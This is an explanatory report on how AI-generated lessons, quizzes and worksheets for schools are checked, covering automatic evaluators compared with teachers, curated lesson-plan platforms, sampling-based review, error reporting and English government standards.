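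Oak runs an automatic evaluator on large batches of lessons to find weak teaching and compare versions of Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) lists the evaluator's 24 checks, which include whether quiz answers are factual, whether explanations address misconceptions, and whether the wording is too American for English schools. The evaluator helps Oak improve Aila, but in 2024 it did not stop faulty lessons from reaching teachers. The team hoped to add a step that would use the evaluator's feedback to correct lessons before teachers saw them.

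### Comparing the evaluator with teachers

The evaluator scored 4,985 lessons and repeatedly gave low marks for whether a quiz's wrong answers were close enough to the right one to make pupils think. To find out whether the quizzes were weak or the evaluator was inaccurate, Clark and colleagues had experienced teachers on Oak's staff rate 311 of the questions from 1 to 5.

Some of the questions were weak. One asked for a positive effect of multinational companies on the food industry and offered one benefit and three harms as answers, so a pupil could answer it without knowing anything about the industry. But the evaluator was also too strict, scoring 75% of the questions lower than the teacher did. The teacher gave a 4 to a question about France's government after the Revolution, but the evaluator marked it down because the answer options (a constitutional monarchy, an absolute monarchy,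 a democratic republic and a socialist state) were very different from one another.

The team rewrote the evaluator's instructions using the teachers' reasons and examples. The evaluator's average score for the French question rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Across all 311 questions, exact matches with teachers rose from 19% to 27%, and agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.32.

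This measure compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce. It squares each difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

κ = 1 − Σ(wᵢⱼ × Oᵢⱼ) / Σ(wᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of items that the teacher scored i and the software scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number to expect if someone shuffled the software's scores at random among the items. Identical scores give a kappa of 1, and scores that match no better than shuffled ones give 0. Here is an invented example:

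| Question | Teacher | Software | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average squared difference is 2. Pairing every teacher score with every software score, as shuffling would do in the long run, gives an average of 4. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Agreement between Oak's evaluator and the teachers was 0.32, which means their squared disagreement was 68% of what randomly shuffled scores would produce. The evaluator's scores typically differed from the teachers' by about 1.7 points on a scale of 1 to 5. That makes them too unreliable to justify approving or rejecting any single question.

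The revised evaluator was a little more useful for flagging poor questions. It gave the lowest score to 78% of the questions that teachers had scored lowest. However, teachers agreed with only 22% of its lowest scores and had rated the rest of those questions higher. Clark and colleagues prefer an evaluator that is too strict to one that misses problems. That makes sense for a team improving a product, but a teacher would soon tire of the false alarms.

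Even 0.32 may be an overestimate, because the team based its new instructions on the same questions it then used to retest the evaluator. But only one teacher rated each question, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between teachers.

A single figure can also hide how the scores differ, and *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) supports looking at the full table of paired scores as well. An evaluator that always scores one point too low is easier to correct than one that scores too high as often as too low. After the revision, Oak's evaluator still scored lower than teachers on 62% of the questions and higher on 11%, so part of its error was a tendency to score low, which can be corrected.

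### Three models rate twelve good units

Judging a whole unit is harder than judging a quiz question. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 12 science units from respected American programmes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated each unit on nine criteria, such as scientific accuracy and the use of students' ideas, giving a score, reasons and a suggestion for each criterion. Two experts then recorded whether they agreed with each of the 324 evaluations, giving 648 expert reviews.

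| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score given (0 to 3) | 2.81 | 2.96 | 2.18 |
| Experts agreed with the score | 84% | 87% | 37% |
| Experts agreed with the reasons | 85% | 92% | 82% |
| Experts agreed with the suggestion | 77% | 89% | 81% |

The study cannot show which model would notice a bad unit, because the researchers deliberately chose only high-quality ones. Gemini seems the best judge, but its average of 2.96 means that it gave top marks almost every time, and a program that gave every unit a 3 would probably have done about as well. The experts also saw each score before deciding whether they agreed with it, and the Greek grading experiment suggests that this pulls people towards the score they are shown.

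The experts did not agree closely with each other either, and where they differed, no evaluator could match both. Their kappa was about 0.29 for physical science and just under 0.5 for the other two subjects. In one lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the children to use ideas such as force, and thought the lesson could become "more of an arts-and-crafts exercise".

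The models' reasons and suggestions may therefore be more useful than their scores. A teacher who reads that the sculpture lesson never mentions force can check this in a minute and decide whether it matters.

### Why an evaluator needs weak examples

A larger test, *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), includes some weaker material. It contains 273 science lessons, averaging about 5,900 words each, and expert ratings of each lesson on 13 criteria. In 1,482 of the 3,549 ratings, the experts found no evidence in the lesson on that criterion. Of the remaining ratings, 54% were "extensive", the top score, and only 135 (6.5%) were "inadequate".

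| Model | Exact matches with experts | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on expert ratings | 46% | 0.26 |

The model with the most exact matches had a kappa of zero, apparently because it gave the most common score nearly every time. Doing this matches the experts' scores more than half the time but never identifies a faulty item. If a supplier advertises an evaluator's accuracy without saying how many items were faulty, the evaluator may have the same problem.

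The imbalance also makes an evaluator harder to train. A model learns from examples how experts distinguish an acceptable lesson from a poor one. If 94% of the examples are acceptable or better, it can reduce its errors by rating every lesson acceptable. Borderline lessons are especially useful for training, since almost any evaluator can recognise that a lesson with no activities is poor. But published collections mostly leave out the lessons that reviewers rejected.

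The training set for *SciEval* contained only 101 "inadequate" ratings. The researchers tripled that number by adding variants made by translation, which helped raise the trained model's kappa from 0.20 to 0.26. A hundred distinct weak lessons would probably have improved the model more.

People also needed practice. The two researchers who transferred the official ratings to individual lessons started with a kappa of only 0.23. After they discussed their disagreements and agreed on rules, it rose to 0.72 on the same lessons, and it was 0.86 on a later set. A vague rubric may therefore explain some of the low agreement between software and experts.

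All of the models in the test were small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. It may matter more to teachers that the models struggled to find the passages that justified a score. In an example the researchers examined closely, both versions of Qwen gave the right score but cited the wrong pages. A teacher who has to search a 16-page lesson for the evidence saves little time.

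### Detecting badly written test questions

Multiple-choice questions should be easier to check, because educators have long had lists of flaws to look for. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of software that looks for such flaws. SAQUET, a tool that Moore helped build, checks for 19 flaws using simple rules, language analysis and a language model.

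SAQUET agreed with experts on 94.1% of its decisions about 271 questions. But most questions have few of the flaws it checks for, so a program that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed with them on 93.1%.

Results for individual flaws are more informative. Researchers often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. SAQUET's F1 score was 1 for gaps in the middle of a question, but ranged from 0 to 0.46, depending on the subject, for questions with more than one correct answer. That was the most common flaw in the anatomy questions that Lopiano and colleagues tested, so the software was worst at finding a flaw that models often produce.

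A dental study in the review shows a similar pattern. Experts had found 44 flaws in 43 questions, and GPT-4 caught 12 of them:

| Flaw | Caught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate question | 7 of 7 |
| Poor wrong options | 3 of 8 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 1 of 6 |
| Off-topic question | 1 of 23 |

Another method has two models answer each question and flags the question if both give the same answer but their answer differs from the key. In a study of pharmacology questions, this caught 35% of the defective ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones. The check is cheap and worth running, but it would miss most defects.

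Newer models do better, but not on every kind of question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models check the same 19 rules. On questions written to test AI, ordinary kappa, which ignores the size of a disagreement, reached 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.50 for GPT-5. On exam questions for students, the figures were 0.33 and 0.30. An updated SAQUET reached 0.48 on the exam questions, but its makers had tuned it on those questions.

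When software rewrites flawed questions, it can leave flaws in place, add new ones or change what a question tests. In a test described by Moore and Diana, models revised a set of questions, nearly all of which had at least two flaws. Afterwards, about two-thirds still had two or more, and the checking software found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. In a small economics study, 17 of 20 revised questions were free of flaws, but only 14 still tested what the author had intended.

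### When the judge makes the writer's mistake

In late 2024, Aila and its evaluator ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Clark (2025), in *How do we ensure our AI-generated resources are high-quality?*, adds that Oak used the lessons from the teachers' ratings to revise both Aila's instructions and the evaluator's. This is a sensible way to improve quizzes, but it means that Aila and the evaluator share the same knowledge and the same definition of a good question. If the model is wrong about a topic, Aila may write a wrong answer key and the evaluator may then pass it. Repeated sampling may also miss the error, because every sample comes from the same model.

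Using another company's model to check the materials helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When judging answers, models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

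This has not gone away with better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that they were unrelated. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth with this formula, where ρ is the average correlation:

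n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The three judges thus provided about as much independent evidence as one and a half independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. The questions were general, so the correlation may differ for lessons.

Tests on students' work support the same conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave current low-cost models from three companies the same rubrics. On essays by people learning English, the models matched the human score only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas one human rater matched the others about 51% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human raters. More expensive models from the same companies made many of the same errors. The models were given no sample essays showing how raters used the scale,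 which may explain some of the gap. One specialised scoring system, Perplexity's Decider, did about as well as the human raters on these essays.

*Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) describes a common precaution. Three models from different companies score each video segment, and the software accepts the average only if the scores are within one point of each other. This rule catches a model that unduly favours its own work, but it misses a mistake that all three models make.

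A better safeguard gives the judge information that the writer's mistake cannot affect. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a model scored answers by comparing them with an expert's answer. Its agreement with another expert's scores was 0.655, on a version of kappa that does not square the differences. Writing a reference answer for every new exercise would bring back the work that AI was supposed to save, but a calculator, a set of tested programs or the class textbook can replace the reference answer when checking for some faults.

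### A platform that filters its own exercises

Some students already depend on automatic evaluation. Campus AI, a test preparation app, generates exercises from each student's uploaded notes and readings, so only one person reads most of its material. The company's own researchers report that a panel of models rejects about 36% of the exercises before students see them. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced high school teachers rated 446 exercises that had passed the panel.

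| Teachers' rating | Share of exercises |
|---|---|
| Good | 86.5% |
| Confusing | 5.6% |
| More than one valid answer | 3.6% |
| Factually incorrect | 2.2% |
| Irrelevant | 2.0% |

On average, a student who does 20 of these exercises would meet two or three that a teacher would object to, but fewer than one with a factual error. Finding most of the remaining faults requires a reader who understands the question.

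The study does not show how much the filter helped, because teachers did not rate the exercises it rejected. If half of those were bad, the filter cut the share of bad exercises from about 27% to 13.5%. If only 13.5% of them were bad, it discarded more than a third of the exercises without reducing the share of bad ones. Teachers could show how much it helped by rating a few hundred rejected exercises without knowing which ones the filter had rejected.

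## How should review be organised?

Teachers checking alone miss some faults, and software misses others. A school system that uses generated materials has to decide who reviews them, when, and who pays for the time. Existing arrangements fall into five broad types.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each teacher alone | The class teacher | Before the lesson | Every teacher repeats the work | Depends on one person's knowledge and time |
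| Shared stock | Experts, then teachers | Before publication, then before the lesson | Experts' time, once per item | Experts don't know the class |
| Adapted expert content | The experts who write it | Before release | Writing it | Nobody reads each student's sequence |
| Student review | Classmates, with spot checks by the instructor | Before an item joins the collection | Students' time | Beginners miss subtle mistakes |
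| Direct delivery | Whoever monitors the software | After students have used it | Low at first | The first readers bear the mistakes |

If 500 teachers each generate a 20-item worksheet on adding fractions and spend five minutes on each item, long enough to solve it and compare it with the textbook, they spend 833 hours in total. If one expert checks a single worksheet for all of them, the check takes 1 hour 40 minutes. Even if every teacher then reads it for ten minutes, the total is only about 85 hours. But any mistake they all miss reaches 500 classes, so a shared worksheet deserves a more careful check than one teacher has time for.

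Student review costs the school little but takes a lot of students' time. If three students spent five minutes each on every item in the hypothetical 36,000-item course, the review would take 9,000 hours, or more than nine hours for each of the 950 students in the Auckland course. Software can pick out suspicious items for the instructor, as on the platform that Denny and colleagues used. Those items probably contain more faults, but the instructor should also check some items at random to estimate how many faults remain in the rest.

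### Shiksha Copilot: 23 curators and 1,043 teachers

Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Shiksha Copilot*, describe a shared stock of generated lesson plans in the Indian state of Karnataka. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 1,043 teachers at 757 government schools used the tool. A local education organisation paid for it with philanthropic grants. The process had five steps:

1. **Textbooks.** Software indexed the state's textbooks so that the model, GPT-4o, could draw on them.
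2. **Objectives.** The model drafted the learning objectives for each lesson. A curator, who had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, corrected and expanded them.
3. **English plan.** The model wrote a plan in the five-stage format that the state requires, and a curator rated and edited it block by block.
4. **Kannada plan.** Another model translated the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-speaking curator corrected it.
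5. **Customising.** Teachers opened the plans, mostly on their phones, and made their own copies, which they could edit.

| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans analysed | 965 | 26 |
| Blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Copies that teachers made | 4,064 | 1,480 |
| Teachers' rating: very good | 87% | 81% |
| Teachers' rating: needs improvement | 11% | 18% |
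| Teachers' rating: not usable | about 3% | about 1% |

Most changes to the English plans affected only formatting. Curators changed the content of about 1.2% of the blocks, often because a multiple-choice question had wrong answer options. The draft objectives needed much more work. For example, those for a lesson on the reflection of light covered basic definitions but left out image formation and the types of mirror. Once curators had improved the objectives, the plans usually needed few changes. One curator thought that setting objectives required an expert, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three problems in a typical plan. If so, experts' time is best spent on the objectives, because they shape everything the model writes afterwards.

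The Kannada plans had the same teaching structure but were badly translated. The model used the word for "glasses" instead of "mirrors", and "uniformity" instead of "symmetry". Curators changed 99% of the blocks in mathematics, where many technical terms are uncommon in everyday speech.

Reviewing each plan separately did not prevent faults across the collection. Treasure hunts and matching exercises recurred, partly because the designers wanted activities that needed no equipment. Some curators saw the repetition as a limitation, but teachers generally did not mind and added their own variations. Teachers complained more about the lack of pictures in plans on topics such as parallelograms and photosynthesis, because they had to search for pictures online. Some "beginner" materials also assumed number skills that a sixth-grade class was still learning.

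### Quality or light checking?

Rejection rates are hard to interpret because a low rate could mean that the plans were good or that teachers did not look closely. Teachers rejected only about 1% of the Kannada plans, but they saw them after curators had rewritten nearly every block, so the rate reflects the curators' work more than the model's.

Teachers also had reasons to accept an imperfect plan. Officials required written lesson plans, which typically took 45 to 90 minutes each, and most teachers could now produce one in under 15 minutes. To satisfy officials, a plan had to be in the right format but did not have to work well in class. About 61% of users made all their plans in a single day. If they rated the plans that day, they had not yet taught most of them.

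Teachers edited about 1.5% of their copies on the platform, but this is weak evidence that they used the rest unchanged. In interviews, experienced teachers described adapting plans in their heads or adding material from colleagues. One English teacher said a single lesson could take 10 to 15 class periods, though the submitted plan was one page long.

The curators' work is also hard to judge from the number of edits. Individual curators changed between 0% and 16.67% of the English blocks they reviewed, and edit rates varied much more between curators than between subjects. A curator who changed nothing may have received excellent plans or skimmed them. Only one curator reviewed each plan, so the study cannot show which happened.

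A second, independent reviewer would help. If reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10 and they have 6 in common, a standard estimate of the total is:

faults found by A × faults found by B ÷ faults found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The reviewers together found 16 different faults, so about 4 probably remain. There may be more, because some faults are hard for everyone to notice. Another test would be to plant a few known faults and count how many of them the reviewers find.

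Teachers reported spending about two hours a week less on planning than before, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure students' learning.

### Experts' content or teachers' own

Squirrel AI, a Chinese company, and Chimple, which works with schools in rural India, divide the work between teachers and AI differently. EdTech Hub, a research partnership on technology in schools, compared them after an online event in July 2025. Squirrel AI's software adapts lessons by experienced teachers to each student. The company reports more than a million learning paths and uses AI "evaluation agents" to check quality. Chimple gives teachers AI tools to generate game-like materials for their own classes and has teachers verify the results.

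Squirrel AI's experts can check each lesson once, however many students use it, but this doesn't show whether the lessons come in a sensible order. A child may get a well-written problem on 5/12 + 7/18 before she has learned to find a common denominator. Nobody can review a million lesson sequences, but the company could look for lessons that students often fail when they take them right after a particular lesson.

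Chimple's teachers know things a central team does not. Its managing director, Srikanth Talapadi, wants materials to fit the language, region, community, class and child, for example by using rice instead of pizza in mathematics problems. But each teacher's check protects fewer children than a central check does, and she may not know the subject well enough to catch every mistake.

The two approaches could be combined by having experts check the mathematics and teachers change the setting. Someone would still have to check the result, because changing the setting can introduce errors. If Maya eats 1/4 of a pot of rice instead of 1/4 of a pizza, the fraction still works, but a diagram with eight equal slices no longer makes sense. EdTech Hub gives no error rates for either company, so its comparison does not show which approach lets through fewer mistakes.

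Mark West of UNESCO suggested at the event that governments may prefer materials tailored to a class, school or country, so that students still share an experience. Reviewers would also have less to check, because a class of thirty would need one version instead of thirty.

### When students are the first to read it

Some generated materials reach students without even a quick check. *Welcome to 'Mane'?* (Burns, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Kentucky sent students home with packets containing AI-generated errors, including a map of the United States that labelled Maine "Mane". AI tools are known to be bad at labelling maps. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a trainer in South Carolina who asked an AI tool for a world map to show teachers why they should not trust it too much. The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt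 "Sopth". An adult who looked at the Kentucky map for a minute would probably have noticed the mistakes, so the school needed a basic check more than an expert review.

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, uses software for most academic teaching. Students spend about two hours a day on it, while adults called guides motivate them. According to Arshad's *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (2026), guides don't plan lessons. They generally aren't trained educators either, according to *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* in Scientific American.

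404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, based on internal documents and former employees' accounts, reports that Alpha's AI generated faulty lessons that sometimes did "more harm than good". An internal assessment called the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern", according to Chris Walker's *AI School Praised by McMahon Reportedly Does "More Harm Than Good"* (2026). WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) reports that the faults included illogical multiple-choice questions.

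Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology and its use of AI. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything" to improve it. Carl Hendrick, who leads that team, argues that teaching quality already varies enormously in ordinary schools, while a company can update software in every classroom at once.

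The internal assessment shows that someone at Alpha was looking for faults. How many faulty lessons students had already used matters more, and "sometimes" could mean a handful or thousands. Test results cannot establish that number. Arshad reports that 42% of Alpha's students met its goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading, but a student could easily miss such an ambitious goal even with faultless lessons. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that only 10% of students at an Alpha-affiliated charter school in Arizona were at the expected level in mathematics in preliminary results, against a forecast of 60%. Bad materials could explain that result, but so could the students' earlier schooling or the lack of teachers.

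Arshad reports that over 2,600 students at public schools in Texas and South Carolina also use Alpha's software. Their districts would learn more from an independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen lessons, with the results made public, than from the current dispute.

### What a sample of 300 items can show

Checking all 36,000 items of the invented course at five minutes each would take 3,000 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 25. If 1% of the items were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 with no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If she finds one error, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

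Even an error rate just below 1% would leave nearly 360 faulty items in the course. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If she notices only 60% of them, finding none shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1.7%.

A sample drawn from the whole course can miss errors concentrated in one part of it. Suppose 2% of the items in one of the four languages are wrong, and the other three languages have no errors. That language would have 180 faulty items, but a sample of 300 from the whole course would have a 22% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing 300 items from each language would take 100 hours and almost certainly reveal the problem. Shiksha Copilot's English and Kannada plans show how large the difference between languages can be.

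Sampling also fails for rare but serious errors. Imagine that 3 of the 36,000 items include instructions for students to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. A sample of 300 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 22,700 items. This would take nearly 1,900 hours, and they could still miss the other two. It makes more sense to search for every item that mentions chemicals, medicines or self-harm and have an expert read them all.

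A sample is also weak evidence of the quality of items that a different model or prompt will produce later. Lopiano and colleagues' anatomy questions, for example, became less accurate when the prompts specified harder ones. A supplier that changed its model or prompt every month would need twelve new samples a year, or 300 hours of checking. Such changes don't affect items that reviewers have already approved, unless someone regenerates them, which is another advantage of a fixed stock.

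### Matching the check to the risk

The more students use an item, the more checking it justifies. Suppose 2% of items are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error wastes ten minutes for every student who uses the item. Checking an item then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.12 minutes per student. If a reviewer's time is valued the same as a student's, a five-minute check saves more time than it takes once about 42 students use the item. On these assumptions, an exercise written for one child is not worth checking, unless an error in it could injure the child or lose her a place at university.

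The stakes, the audience and the ease of checking matter too. The evidence supports a scheme along these lines:

| Material | Reason for the level of review | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or programming practice for many students | Programs can settle many of the answers | Software checks every item; people read those it flags and a random sample |
| A worksheet for one class | The teacher can correct a mistake on the board | The teacher solves every item and compares it with the textbook |
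| Explanations of new ideas for children or beginners | They are unlikely to notice a false statement | A subject teacher reads everything |
| Translations and formats for disabled students | The class teacher often can't judge them | Someone who reads the language or uses the format checks everything |
| Exams, practical science and health advice | One mistake may do serious harm | Two experts check everything independently |
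| Exercises written on demand for one student | Nobody else may ever read them | Software checks the answer against a calculation or vetted source; otherwise the student gets an item from the stock |

A material that belongs in two rows should get the stricter check, so a translated exam needs two experts who can read the language.

Software can help decide which items people review. In *Leveraging Generative AI and Audio-Visual Cloning to Democratise Digital Learning*, Montebello, Azzopardi and colleagues describe a system that estimates the probability of various faults in a text, such as unsupported facts and stereotypes. If the probability passes a threshold, an educator has to approve the text. The system also sends mentions of violence or drugs to the educator instead of blocking them automatically, because some courses need to cover these topics.

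Filtering can save a lot of review time even if the software is mediocre. Suppose it catches 35% of faulty items and wrongly flags 7% of sound ones, as the check on pharmacology questions did. If 2% of the 36,000 items are faulty, it will flag about 2,720 items, including 252 faulty ones. Reading only the flagged items would take 227 hours, compared with 3,000 for all of them, and a reviewer would see more than four times as many faulty items per hour. But 468 faulty items would remain, or 1.3% of the course, so filtering is suitable only where an occasional mistake does little harm.

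### Labels, records, reports and withdrawal

Some faults will reach students under any scheme, so people need to be able to report and remove them. A useful label states who checked the material and what they checked, such as "A science teacher checked the answers in March 2026. Nobody has checked the reading level." A label that only reads "AI-generated" may be less useful. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers corrected an unfairly harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. Labels can also mark a whole product as experimental. Oak National Academy first put Aila on a separate "labs" website for this reason, as its chief executive, John Roberts, recalls in *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026).

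A version record should list the model, prompt and sources used to make each item, and the people who checked or changed it. Without this record, a school may not know that its software has changed. Apfel (2026), in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, reports that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product is effective. When someone finds a mistake, the record also helps reviewers find other items made from the same prompt, which may contain the same mistake.

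Reporting works best for items that many students use. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. If thirty students see the same faulty item and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.85^30, or more than 99%. For an item written for one student, the chance stays at 15%. The learners in the experiment were adults who could earn a bonus for reporting, so schoolchildren may report far less. If each child had a 1% chance of reporting the error, the chance of at least one report from a class of thirty would be 26%.

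A report helps other students only if someone acts on it. Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025) reports that students at the University of Staffordshire objected to apparently AI-written slides in a coding class, but the university kept using them. In Shiksha Copilot, teachers could correct only their own copies of a plan, so their corrections did not reach others who used it. Dennison and colleagues recommend letting such corrections benefit all later users.

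A better procedure would be to suspend the item as soon as a credible report arrives, correct it, check related items and tell the students who have already used it. Telling them matters because removing a worksheet from the website doesn't correct a false rule that a child has already learned from it.

### Objections to a graded scheme

Someone has to judge how risky an item is before anyone has read it properly. The problem about Maya watching her weight was harmful, even though a fractions problem looks safe. Suppliers also have a reason to describe their products as low-risk. Reviewing random samples from the supposedly safe categories would catch some of these mistakes but could miss rare ones.

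Having two people check the material can also make each of them less careful. If an expert and a teacher each catch 60% of the errors independently, together they catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, fewer than one careful person would. Giving them different jobs should help. The expert could check the answers and the curriculum, and the teacher could check whether the material suits her class.

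A simpler alternative is to ban generated materials. Altavena (2026) reports in *We found what looked like AI slop on Teachers Pay Teachers* that the site announced such a ban in October 2026. Some sellers objected that the site's new restrictions would make it harder for teachers to earn money. A ban avoids the work of reviewing generated materials, but the site still has to identify them, even when a teacher has heavily edited them. A ban also leaves in place weak human-written lessons like those that Polikoff and Dean's experts found, which is a good reason to apply the same checks to materials from any source.

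The strictest checks may also keep materials from the students who have the fewest. If two experts must approve every science text in a minority language and the ministry can find only one, children may wait years for a book. For an ordinary reading text, the ministry could reasonably publish after one check, label the text as provisional and invite corrections. It should still have a second chemist check instructions for an experiment with acid before publishing them.

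## What do governments require, and who answers for mistakes?

Official rules on AI in schools deal mostly with harmful content, personal data and cheating. Few cover whether a generated worksheet is correct or teaches well. England and, for most materials, the European Union leave those questions mainly to teachers and schools. South Korea had officials approve its AI textbooks before students used them, but the books lost their legal status within six months.

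### What suppliers must show in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can also use them when choosing products. A supplier that builds on another company's model must make sure that the model also meets the standards.

Suppliers should state a product's purpose, the learners it suits and the subject it covers. They should test it with a realistic range of users, test each new version for safety before release, assess its risks and offer a formal way to complain. They should not exaggerate what it can do, and they need "robust and transparent evidence" for their claims. The Department for Education has not always been this careful itself. Its *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) repeats teachers' reports that Aila saved them three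 to four hours a week, but the later randomised trial measured a saving of 49 minutes.

Suppose a worksheet tool gives 4/12 as the answer to the pizza problem. No standard sets a minimum level of factual accuracy or requires someone who knows the subject to read the output. Under the closest standards, a product should "consistently perform as intended" and not mislead users or show "unjustified confidence". A school could cite these if the tool kept making the same mistake, but they don't specify how many wrong answer keys are too many.

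| What the standards cover | Tools that write materials for teachers | Tools that pupils use |
|---|---|---|
| Security, data protection and copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk assessment and complaints | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering of harmful content | No | Yes |
| Records of prompts and responses | No | Yes |
| Limits on giving pupils the answer | No | Yes |
| Minimum factual accuracy | No | No |
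| Expert review of the materials | No | No |

The standards come closest to addressing teaching quality in their limits on giving answers. By default, a tool should not give pupils final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint or ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. This addresses a real problem, since students in an earlier trial often just asked ChatGPT for the answer. But a beginner may not know how to attempt anything, and worked solutions can teach, as ChatGPT's checked solutions did in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing what a pupil already knows, so a supplier that follows the rule closely may withhold examples from the pupils who most need them.

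The record-keeping standard is meant to catch harmful content, but it could also help with errors. If a pupil comes to class with a false rule about fractions, a teacher could look up the explanation the software gave.

### What schools and teachers must do

English schools have a legal duty to filter harmful content. *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, by the online safety charity SWGfL, summarises the safeguarding guidance that schools must follow from September 2026. Schools must review their filtering and monitoring at least once a year and record the checks. For how this applies to AI, the guidance refers them to the Department for Education's product safety document. None of these measures checks whether an answer key is right.

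*AI in schools and colleges* allows teachers to create resources with AI if they check that the output is accurate and appropriate. It adds that "the final responsibility always rests with them and their school or college".

Two years earlier, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) had taken much the same position. It made the person who produced a document, and their organisation, professionally responsible for its content. It also warned that people can sense-check AI output only if they have enough knowledge to compare it with. The department therefore recognised the difficulty a geography teacher would have in checking AI output for a physics class she was covering, but gave her the same responsibility as a physicist.

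Oak National Academy divides responsibility similarly. Urquhart (2026), in *Choosing AI for your school?*, writes that Oak is accountable for how Aila works and for its safety, while the teacher "remains the decision-maker throughout". She says that accuracy is consistently teachers' top concern and that they can report problems to Oak's specialists. This division makes sense for a lesson plan because the teacher can change anything in it before pupils see it.

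It works less well for a chatbot that pupils use directly. The teacher didn't produce the chatbot's explanation and can't check it before the pupil reads it. Schools can decide whether to allow such tools and must supervise pupils closely if they do. But a teacher supervising thirty conversations can't also check every fact in them.

### A certificate that covers safety

The government is considering a stronger check on suppliers. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) describes plans published on 10 November for the Department for Education to certify educational software itself. Taking part could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the plans cover AI tutors and would require products to minimise the risk of "emotional or developmental harm to children".

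This goes further than the government was previously willing to go. *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, reports that ministers earlier rejected calls for enforceable standards and promised only to "consider consulting" on certification.

A certificate's value depends on how products are tested. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational platforms, told Parliament that existing approaches rely on suppliers' documents and don't test whether products work safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of what the software does. During these audits, subject teachers could also read a random sample of the software's exercises. However, the planned certificate would cover safety, so schools couldn't treat it as proof of accuracy.

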